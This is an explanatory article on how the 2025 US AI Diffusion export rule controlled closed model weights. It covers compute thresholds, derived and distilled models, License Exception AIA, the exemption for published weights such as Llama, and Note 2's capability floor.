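# How the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule Treated Model Weights Derived from Other Models

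## What was the AI Diffusion rule, and what terms does it depend on?

The AI Diffusion rule was a United States regulation on the export of advanced AI chips and the most heavily trained AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The department decided in May 2025 to rescind the rule, before anyone had to comply with it. "Diffusion" here means the spread of AI around the world and is unrelated to the diffusion models that generate images.

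The US had controlled exports of advanced chips since October 2022, but not exports of AI models. *The Parting Blow*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the AI Diffusion rule's controls on models as the first ever. The rule controlled a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Its full text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which amends an older and much larger body of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and is hard to understand without them.

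### How US export controls work

The EAR cover "dual-use" items, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Guidance* describes as mainly commercial goods, software and technology that may also have military applications. The regulations apply to all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain items that foreigners make with US technology or equipment. The foreign direct product rules cover that last category.

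An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. To find out whether it needs one, an exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The AI Diffusion rule created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment or software. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. Most commercial products are EAR99 and generally need no license, according to the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration.

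Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. Whether the exporter needs a license depends on those reasons and the destination. If a license is needed, a license exception may still allow the export without an application, as long as the exporter meets the exception's conditions. If no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a license, and BIS reviews the application under a previously announced policy, often a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial". Separate prohibitions on particular users and uses can apply even to an EAR99 item.

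The word "export" covers more than shipping crates abroad. The definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that fixes their scope. Applied to a file of controlled weights, they work like this:

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States, in any manner | A developer copies the file from a server in Virginia to one in Ireland |
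| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Irish data center sends the file on to Brazil |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The Brazilian recipient gives the file to another Brazilian company |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency | A laboratory in California gives the file to a visiting researcher from India |

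Deemed exports could have been a serious problem for AI companies, which employ many foreign nationals. BIS therefore waived the new license requirement for permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 allied and partner destinations.

Two common activities fall outside the table. Sending unclassified technology abroad under end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided that the encryption meets the required standard and nobody intentionally stores the file in an arms-embargoed country. A developer also doesn't export a model's weights by letting foreign customers use the model over the internet, because the customers receive only the model's answers and the weights stay where they are. BIS deliberately left that kind of access unrestricted because it wanted foreign users to have the capabilities of the best models while it controlled where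 the weights were stored.

### Weights, operations and the ways to alter a model

An AI model is a program that puts its input through a long series of mathematical operations. The arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but on its own it produces gibberish. Training means feeding the program large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers used in its operations to improve the outputs. The adjusted numbers are the weights. ECCN 4E091 calls them "parameters", which it defines as "any value learned during training".

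The weights are the part of a model worth stealing, because someone who has them, along with suitable hardware and code, can run the model without its developer's knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security also worried that access to the weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon.

The rule's yardstick for how advanced a model is was the number of mathematical operations that went into training it. The count takes in the initial training run, which developers call pre-training, and all later training. It leaves out the work of collecting and curating the data. A technical note to ECCN 4E091 works through the simplest case, a network with a single layer in which every input connects to every output:

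- With *I* inputs and *O* outputs, the layer has *N* = *I* × *O* weights.
- Running one piece of data forward through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2*N* operations.
- Working backward from the error, to find out how each weight should change, takes twice as many, or 4*N*.
- One piece of data therefore costs 6*N* operations, and a data set of *D* pieces costs 6*ND*.

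The threshold in ECCN 4E091 is 10^26 operations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed a quadrillion (10^15) operations every second would need nearly 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days. This is consistent with BIS's description of training advanced models, which it says takes thousands of advanced chips several months or more. Under the formula, a language model with a trillion weights, all used at every step, would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

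Once a model exists, there are much cheaper ways to make another from it.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the weights, and its operations are added to those already used to train the model. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 1.5 × 10^25 to fine-tune has a total of 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

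*Quantization* means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on less hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size and generally reduces the model's quality somewhat. The simplest form just rounds the weights. It involves no training, so it adds nothing to the count of operations, even though it changes nearly every number in the file.

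*Distillation* is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, but nobody copies the teacher's weights, and the person doing the distilling doesn't need to have them. Unlike fine-tuning and quantization, distillation doesn't produce derived weights, meaning weights that someone made by altering or further training another model's.

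Training on another model's outputs could still affect a model's operation count. Under another technical note to ECCN 4E091, if more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. Suppose a teacher model with unpublished weights took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a student model took 3 × 10^25, half of them on the teacher's unpublished outputs. The student's official total would be at least 2.3 × 10^26, nearly eight times what its own training used.

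### Three parts and three groups of destinations

The Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as a three-pronged strategy in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

Most of the rule's text covered chips and drew on existing controls. BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, then eased it with license exceptions and a program for data-center operators it had vetted. It set a quota through 2027 for most countries and would refuse further licenses once a country had used up its quota.

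The rule introduced a license requirement for exporting the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exemptions and exceptions determined much of its effect. A new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to weights that companies produced outside the United States on chips or servers subject to the EAR. BIS controlled both chips and weights because each control covered a gap in the other. A country without the chips could not train such a model, but it would not need to if it could obtain the weights.

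The remaining part of the rule set security conditions for companies that stored controlled weights abroad under the license exception. They had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, limit how fast information could leave through any interface to the weights so that nobody could copy the file out unnoticed, and vet the people with access. The data centers also had to meet federal cybersecurity standards.

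The strictness of these controls would depend on the destination. They would be loosest for the listed destinations: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The controls would be strictest for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which the EAR call Country Group D:5. BIS left its strict chip rules for these destinations unchanged.

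All other countries fell in between, including India, Brazil, Israel and some close US allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list, and Poland and Portugal were not among them.

How BIS treated a company depended on both its location and where it, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. For example, the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the license exception for the listed destinations merely because it was in Germany.

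### Dates and legal form

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, two days later. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, except with the security conditions on stored weights, which they had until January 15, 2026, to meet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* notes that license exceptions and authorizations were available on publication to companies able to move quickly.

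The rule could be in force before anyone had to obey it partly because BIS issued it as an interim final rule. US agencies normally propose a rule, take public comments and then issue a final version. An interim final rule skips the proposal. American Action Forum's *Interim Final Rules* explains that such a rule takes effect on publication, when the agency invites comments, and that the agency may revise it in response. BIS could do this because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, exempts rules made under it from the usual notice-and-comment requirement. BIS set the comment deadline for May 15, also the main compliance date, so the rule that companies read in January was already law but still open to revision.

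### Copies and descendants

Export controls developed around physical goods. A machine tool exported under license remains a single object that an inspector can visit. Model weights are easy to copy, and BIS gave this as a reason for strict controls, because a stolen file can go anywhere in the world at once and would be hard to contain after a single leak.

Alteration is the harder problem. If a control covered only the exact numbers in a file, a few minutes of fine-tuning would be enough to escape it, so it must also address models made from the controlled one. Published weights, which the rule left free, raise the same question. If everything built on a published model were also free, a developer could take a small one, add an enormous amount of private training, and export the result without a license. But if only the published weights themselves were free, a hospital might need a license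 for its fine-tuned model because of training that someone else had done and given away. A count of operations can settle only some of these cases, because it distinguishes a light fine-tune from a second training run but does not change when a model is quantized.

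## Which closed model weights needed an export license?

For most closed models, the amount of computation used in training determined whether the weights needed a license. ECCN 4E091 covers the weights of any AI model that took 10^26 or more operations to train, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to send such weights to any country, including allies. Two notes exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. A license exception also let companies from the listed destinations store controlled weights in most countries without applying to BIS.

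### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry contained no test of a model's purpose or abilities. BIS described its target elsewhere in the rule as "dual-use" models, but the entry did not use that term, so it would have covered a weather model with enough training just as it would a chatbot. It covered only the weights, not the program code or architecture.

BIS gave two reasons for control. Regional stability applied to every destination and accounted for nearly all the license requirements. Anti-terrorism added a separate requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

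A model's operation count could include the operations used to train another model if the developer had used that model's unpublished outputs. BIS treated different versions of one model as a single source of data, so that a developer could not stay under the ten percent limit by spreading the work over several fine-tuned copies. If several closed models supplied the data, BIS counted only the one that had taken the most operations to train, to keep the totals from growing too large. Suppose a student model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and learned from two closed teachers that took 4 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25. Its total would be 9 × 10^25, plus the operations used to generate the data. Counting both teachers would have put it at 1.3 × 10^26, over the threshold.

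The new foreign direct product rule applied to weights produced abroad because it treated the data center as the plant that produced them and the chips as a "major component" of that plant. A French company that trained a large enough model in France on such chips would have needed US authorization to send its own weights to Brazil.

### License Exception AIA

That authorization could come from License Exception AIA, short for Artificial Intelligence Authorization, in section 740.27 of the EAR. It was the only license exception open to controlled weights. To use it, an exporter had to check the following:

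1. The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in a listed destination.
2. The recipient is not located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
3. The weights will sit in a facility that meets three sets of security conditions, which BIS wrote for vetted data-center operators but applied here to any facility.

Lawyers described the first condition in different ways. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* ties the exception to the location of the headquarters. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* extends it to any end user located in a listed destination. On Milbank's reading, an Indian company's German subsidiary could have received the weights, but BIS's own explanation of the exception rules that out.

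A company that exported weights under AIA had to keep records, but it did not need the signed buyer certification that chip exporters had to get and, for large orders, send to BIS. BIS would therefore not automatically have learned that a company had moved a controlled model abroad.

The security conditions were much heavier. They are in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR.

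Paragraph 14 set requirements for the building and its computer systems. The data center had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services, along with some extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The operator needed defenses against tampering and a plan to keep anyone from seizing the chips. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

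Paragraph 15 covered the theft of weights over a network. The cap on each interface's data rate depended on how much data the interface needed to send out. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow and well-defined, such as one that only answers queries. Most commercial services would probably have fallen under this condition. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills 2 terabytes, and extracting it in six months (about 15.8 million seconds) would require roughly 127 kilobytes per second. At about four bytes of text per token, that is some 32,000 tokens per second across all users, which a popular chatbot would easily exceed.

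Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet personnel and run a program to detect insider threats. The operator had to bar from unescorted roles anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for a private company from such a country needed additional vetting but were not disqualified.

It is not entirely clear whether a facility inside a listed destination had to meet these security conditions, though a cautious company would have done so. The only authorization that section 740.27 gave for weights included the conditions, with no exception for allies. But BIS introduced them as a safeguard for places with a heightened risk of diversion, and its separate terms for vetted data-center operators applied them only to storage outside the listed destinations.

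### Employees and remote users

BIS's waiver for deemed exports to permanent employees, in section 742.6(a)(13), applies regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a California laboratory could have worked with the weights without a license. A visiting student might not have qualified. The waiver lifts only the regional stability requirement, which appears to leave the anti-terrorism requirement in place for Iranian, Syrian and North Korean citizens. It also covers only access to the weights, so it would not have applied to an employee who took a copy of the file to Shanghai, which would have been an ordinary export.

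Foreign customers could still use models remotely through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send queries to a model. In its terms for vetted data-center operators, BIS said it would prohibit such access abroad only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

Renting out chips for training posed a greater export risk because the customer keeps the weights. BIS therefore added a "red flag", a warning that exporters are expected to act on. A cloud provider that helped train a controlled model for a company based outside the listed destinations, or for its US subsidiary, had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

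### How BIS would have reviewed applications

Exports that did not fit License Exception AIA needed an individual license. BIS gave three different accounts of how it would treat the applications.

In its general explanation of the weight control, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application. On the next page of the Federal Register, it limited that presumption to unlisted destinations and said it would presume approval for listed ones. Under section 742.6(b)(14), the provision that entered the EAR, the presumption depends on headquarters instead of destination. The section presumes denial for end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the listed destinations, and contains no presumption for anyone else.

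The differences would have mattered in cases like these:

| Recipient of the weights | General explanation | Detailed explanation | Section 742.6(b)(14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian company in Brazil | Denial | Denial | Denial |
| An Indian company's subsidiary in Germany | Denial | Approval | Denial |
| A German company's subsidiary in Brazil, in a facility that fails the security conditions | Denial | Denial | No presumption |
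| A US company's own data center in China | Denial | Denial | No presumption |

The law firms' summaries reflect the confusion. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* (2025) follows the detailed explanation and lists the 19 destinations under a presumption of approval. Milbank tells clients that applications would "generally" face a presumption of denial.

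The text of a regulation normally prevails over the explanation published with it, so section 742.6(b)(14) is the best guide. The inconsistency looks more like a drafting problem than an unstated policy. The general explanation places the presumption in section 742.6(a)(12), although the amendments put the weight provisions in (a)(13) and (b)(14). The new foreign direct product rule refers to the review policy for chips, even though BIS wrote elsewhere that foreign-made weights would get the same review as American ones. BIS could have fixed these inconsistencies in a later version.

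### One model in Norway, Brazil and China

Suppose a US developer has a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and no published model is good enough to exempt it. The developer wants to keep copies in its own data centers abroad so that customers there get faster answers.

Copying the weights to Norway is an export that requires a license unless the developer uses License Exception AIA. The developer is headquartered in the United States and Norway is not an excluded location, so the developer can use AIA if the data center meets the security conditions. Otherwise, it can upgrade the building or apply for a license. According to BIS's detailed explanation, the application would have a presumption of approval.

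Brazil is not on the list, but the answer is the same because AIA depends on where the company receiving the weights is headquartered. The developer can run the model in São Paulo without a license if the facility is secure enough, and Brazilian companies can use it there through an API. AIA does not cover giving the weights to a Brazilian bank, which requires a license and faces a presumption of denial under every version of the policy. It is less clear whether the developer could rent space from a Brazilian cloud company without a license. Section 740.27 does not require the facility's owner to come from a listed destination, but an owner with control over the machines might itself count as a recipient.

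AIA is unavailable for data centers in China, whoever owns them. The developer needs a license, and both of BIS's explanations point to a presumption of denial. Read literally, section 742.6(b)(14) does not create one, because the end user is an American company. This is probably an oversight, since BIS's policy for advanced chips presumes denial both for exports to China and for exports to Chinese companies elsewhere. The literal reading would hardly have saved the application, because BIS can refuse a license without a presumption of denial.

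Outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, the control depended less on where a model ran than on who held its weights and how well they secured them.

### Why BIS controlled weights at this level

BIS controlled weights because an adversary could not use an advanced model without them and could not easily train its own. It considered a single leak enough to justify the strict review policy. It gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and might gain permanent access to all its capabilities. The developer could not recall the weights the way it can cut off a customer who misuses an API.

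BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because government experts expected the next generation of models, at that level, to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. Models below it had already shown "concerning capabilities", BIS wrote, but their weights were stored all over the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so a control would have achieved little. BIS wanted the next models to spread in stages, so that the government could learn what each generation was capable of, and developers could build protections, before the weights were widely available. It did not claim that it could stop them from spreading forever.

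BIS also accepted that American companies might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and License Exception AIA gave them a way to do so.

### Does a count of operations measure capability?

BIS needed a test that an exporter could apply to its own model. It chose training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for performance because a model's performance depends largely on the number of its weights, the size of its training data and the computation spent on training. It also noted that developers set a budget of operations before they start training. But the consensus it cited was that more computation goes with better performance *given a fixed model architecture*, and developers keep changing their architectures and methods. BIS acknowledged this in the same rule, explaining that private algorithmic advances had let closed developers get more capability out of the same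 computing resources.

By December 2026, Anthropic had disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that this figure includes the training after the initial run, which the AI Diffusion rule would also have counted. backslashN called the news really bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. A commenter fairly pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to be above the threshold. Even so, the threshold, which BIS set to catch the next generation of models, would have missed many models well beyond that generation.

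Note 2 could exempt a closed model whose training had used a lot of computation to little effect, but ECCN 4E091 had no way to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

Changes in how developers build models add to the problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, found that the link between capability and the initial training run had weakened. It cited synthetic data, training in which a model plays against itself, and models that spend more computation on each answer. BIS's count captures the first two, at least in part, because it includes later training and some data generation. It omits the computation a model uses when it answers, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability if one of them has learned to reason at length. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI capabilities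 progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The timing is consistent with a weaker link between capability and initial training, but it does not separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation.

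A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either handle many models or keep raising the threshold. This objection conflicts with the previous ones, since a higher threshold would miss even more of the models that are both efficient and capable.

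Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these points but argue that the alternatives are worse. Erben and colleagues list practical advantages: a developer can estimate compute before training, an outsider such as a cloud provider may be able to check it without seeing the developer's secrets, and it tracks cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. They recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time rather than to track a particular level of danger. An earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and closer study of the model, and the results should inform what precautions the developer has to take.

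Training a closed model with more than 10^26 operations triggered a license requirement rather than an examination of the model, and BIS would presumptively deny licenses for recipients from most of the world. Note 2 softened this by taking the model's capabilities into account, but only in comparison with the best published model. A developer could not avoid the requirement by showing that its model was harmless.

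BIS wrote that better measures of capability might become available and that it would consider them. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after its initial training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it, together with other measurements, to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

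Test scores are the more direct option. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines many tests into a single scale that can compare models even if they never took the same ones, and that makes no assumption about how capability grows with computation. Such a scale is less useful for a law that regulates training, because nobody can score a model that does not exist yet. This matters less for export controls, because a company that wants to send weights abroad already has a finished model to test. The harder problem is that a developer who wants to avoid a license has a reason to make its model score badly, and someone else may later get better performance from the same weights.

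## Why were published weights exempt, and how did that free weaker closed models?

The AI Diffusion rule used test scores only in Note 2, which compared closed models with the best published model. Published weights could serve as the basis for comparison because a provision of the EAR older than the rule exempted them from control.

### What "published" means

Section 734.7(a) removes published technology and software from the EAR. According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, an unclassified item is published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Putting it in a public library, handing it out at an open conference and posting it on a public website all count. Weights that meet this definition need neither a license nor a license exception. Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 repeated this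 exemption for published weights and added a new limit for models built on them.

Publishing does not need a license either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to exporters' questions, that the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A developer could therefore post weights for anyone to download, even if sending the same file privately to a bank in Brazil would have required a license. The conditions BIS set for the data-center operators it vetted, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), likewise end by stating that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

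The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) heard objections to the definition of "published" when it adopted the current wording in a 2016 final rule. One commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the website might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the item to stay up. BIS kept the wording. Another commenter pointed out that the definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and answered that other laws deal with such cases. Under a literal reading of the definition, weights that a thief posted online might count as published, although the thief would have broken other laws.

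The definition has two exceptions. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR after publication, and so do files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS can therefore keep a published item under control, but only by amending section 734.7.

### Does the Llama license qualify?

Many developers release weights under licenses that limit what people may do with them. Meta's Llama models were the best-known American example when BIS wrote the rule. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives anyone who accepts it a free, worldwide right to copy, modify and redistribute the weights, on these conditions:

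- Anyone who passes on the weights must include the license and display the words "Built with Llama".
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy.
- Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model get no rights at all unless Meta agrees.
- Meta can terminate the license of anyone who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the weights.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License*, which covers a model with 405 billion weights, has the same use policy requirement and the same limit for large companies.

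The use policy limits what people do with the weights, not whom they give them to, so it is probably not a restriction on dissemination. The attribution terms come closer to being one, but they resemble ordinary copyright terms, and BIS has written that copyright protections do not stop an item from counting as published. The 700-million-user clause is harder to reconcile with the definition because it denies a few very large companies the right to redistribute the weights. BIS's statement on copyright does not address licenses that withhold rights from certain recipients.

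Outside guidance doesn't settle the matter. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* (2020) treats open source software as published if it is publicly available without restrictions on further dissemination, but this only restates the test. The LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further and asserts that all open-weight models, including Llama, qualify automatically.

That is probably the right result for Llama, though "automatically" is too strong. In its explanation of the rule, BIS used "open-weight" and "published" interchangeably and defined closed models as those with unpublished weights. It is unlikely to have meant to class the best-known American open models as closed. But weights under a license that forbade redistribution would not count as published, even if anyone could download them for free. Weights released only to vetted researchers would not normally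 count either, though they might if the developer was sharing them ahead of a planned publication, since section 734.7(a)(5) covers some submissions of that kind.

### Why BIS left published weights alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have amended section 734.7 to keep the most powerful published weights under control, as it had done with gun files. One reason it did not was that it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS also judged that the best published models were weaker than the best closed ones, because the published models' developers had used less computing power and closed developers kept some of their best methods to themselves.

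BIS decided that, "for now", the economic and social benefits of publishing model weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study the safety of published models, governments could examine them for dangers, and small companies could build products that leading AI developers lacked the expertise to make. BIS gave the example of translation, where small firms had used published models to build many of the best applications. It wrote that closed models, by contrast, were useful only to their developers, those who negotiated with the developers or deployers, and anyone who stole them.

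These reasons depended on conditions in January 2025, but the exemption had no expiry date and no upper limit on training compute. A published model trained with 10^27 operations would have been exempt, just like a small one, until BIS changed the regulations.

The decision to wait followed *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that BIS cited. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, wrote it because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required it, and drew on 332 public comments. NTIA looked at "marginal" risks and benefits, meaning those that newly released open weights would add to what closed models, other technologies and earlier open models already presented.

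Published weights carried some of the same risks as stolen ones, because people can remove the safeguards more easily and the developer cannot recall the file. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. But NTIA found that, as of July 2024, no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could already get from the internet.

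NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access. Its recommendations included tracking how long open models take to gain the capabilities of leading closed ones. In the AI Diffusion rule, BIS repeated the commitment to keep monitoring.

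NTIA acknowledged that waiting is risky because, unless research methods improve, evidence that a model is too dangerous to publish may arrive only after someone has published it, when a restriction can do little good.

### How Note 2 exempted weaker closed models

BIS reasoned that nobody who wanted to misuse AI would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download, so requiring a license for the weaker closed model would burden its developer and protect very little. NTIA had been more cautious about this kind of argument, noting that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

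Note 2 turned BIS's reasoning into a calculation:

1. Find the most advanced published model.
2. Measure its capability with "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
3. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. This number is the floor.
4. Count the operations that went into the closed model. If there are fewer than the floor, ECCN 4E091 does not control its weights.

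The floor mattered only if it was above 10^26 operations, because ECCN 4E091 did not cover models trained with less, and in January 2025 it was probably lower. Suppose a developer later published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then be exempt, but one trained with 4 × 10^26 would not.

The floor depends on the number of operations needed to match the published model, which may differ from the number its developer used, because a developer can publish weights and keep its training methods secret. If a secret method let the developer train the model with 8 × 10^25 operations, but the best published methods would take 1.5 × 10^26, the floor is 1.5 × 10^26.

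BIS's explanation of the rule describes a different test. It says that closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful published model would be exempt, which is a direct comparison of capability. Note 2 compares operations. With a floor of 3 × 10^26, the two tests give these results:

| Closed model, compared with the best published one | Operations | Text of Note 2 | BIS's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
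| Weaker | 2 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Stronger, because of better private methods | 2 × 10^26 | Exempt | Controlled |
| Weaker, because of wasteful training | 4 × 10^26 | Controlled | Exempt |
| Stronger | 4 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

The second case is more troubling because BIS itself believed that closed developers had better methods. If the text prevails over BIS's explanation, as it normally does, Note 2 would have exempted some of the models that BIS most wanted to control. A closed model that used a lot of computation but performed poorly would have been exempt only if BIS had followed its explanation.

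The choice of benchmarks left another gap. BIS worried that models trained on chemical or biological data might help non-experts make weapons, but an aggregate of widely used benchmarks is a poor measure of such specialized abilities. A closed biology model below the floor would have been exempt even if no published model came close to it in biology.

### Who would have set the floor

The rule gave no figure for the floor and did not name the benchmarks. BIS said the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models, would determine which published model was the most powerful. An exporter then had two ways to establish that Note 2 exempted its own model.

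A developer could classify its own model by relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, "should such opinions have been published" (Note 2). The note included no other basis for self-classification, so a developer that relied only on its own benchmark comparisons would have been taking a risk.

Otherwise, the exporter could ask BIS to confirm that ECCN 4E091 did not cover the model, through a classification request under a new section 748.3(f). Without guidance, this would have been the safer route, though BIS would then have had to estimate the floor itself.

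Section 748.3(f), as AGORA reproduces it, refers to an "average" of benchmarks, while Note 2 refers to an "aggregate". The difference could change which published model ranks highest. A simple average gives five extra points on an easy test the same weight as five on a hard one, whereas a combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues can account for difficulty. The section also refers exporters to the technical notes for instructions on self-classification, but those instructions are in Note 2.

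### Why the floor would rise, and why it was hard to estimate

As developers published better models, the floor would tend to rise and free more closed models without any change to the regulations. BIS intended this to keep the control on the most advanced models. It also helps keep a fixed threshold from covering more and more models, as long as published models keep improving.

Better training methods would lower the floor if BIS recalculated it. Suppose it takes 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best published model, and a year later new published methods cut this to 10^26. After a recalculation, closed models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would come under control, although they had not changed and their owners might already have sent them abroad. To give exporters certainty, Note 2 stated that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements".

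This certainty had a drawback. With the new methods, a closed developer could use 2.9 × 10^26 operations, just under the old floor, to train a model that would have taken 8.7 × 10^26 a year earlier. That model would probably be well ahead of the best published model and still exempt.

It is also unclear what would happen when a new published model became the most advanced. Suppose it was better than its predecessor, but matching it took only 2 × 10^26 operations because of the new methods. If BIS fixed a separate number for each published model, the floor would fall from 3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26, so releasing a better open model would tighten the control on closed ones. If the floor could never fall, it would stay at 3 × 10^26. The second reading fits BIS's aim better, but Note 2 does not rule out the first.

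The number would have been difficult to estimate. Nobody would train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations just to find the floor, so officials would have had to extrapolate from smaller experiments. A method that halves the computation needed to train a small model may cut it by more or less than half for a large one. Benchmark scores also vary with how long a model is allowed to reason before it answers, and Note 2 set no standard for reasoning time.

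Note 2 also did not specify where the training starts. Anyone who starts with the published weights can match the published model with no further operations, and anyone who trains on its outputs may need far fewer operations than its developer did. BIS presumably meant training from scratch without the published model's outputs, because otherwise the floor would be close to zero.

### Did the exemption help rivals?

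The exemption let anyone, including the Chinese military, use published American weights. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story, describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model, to make ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

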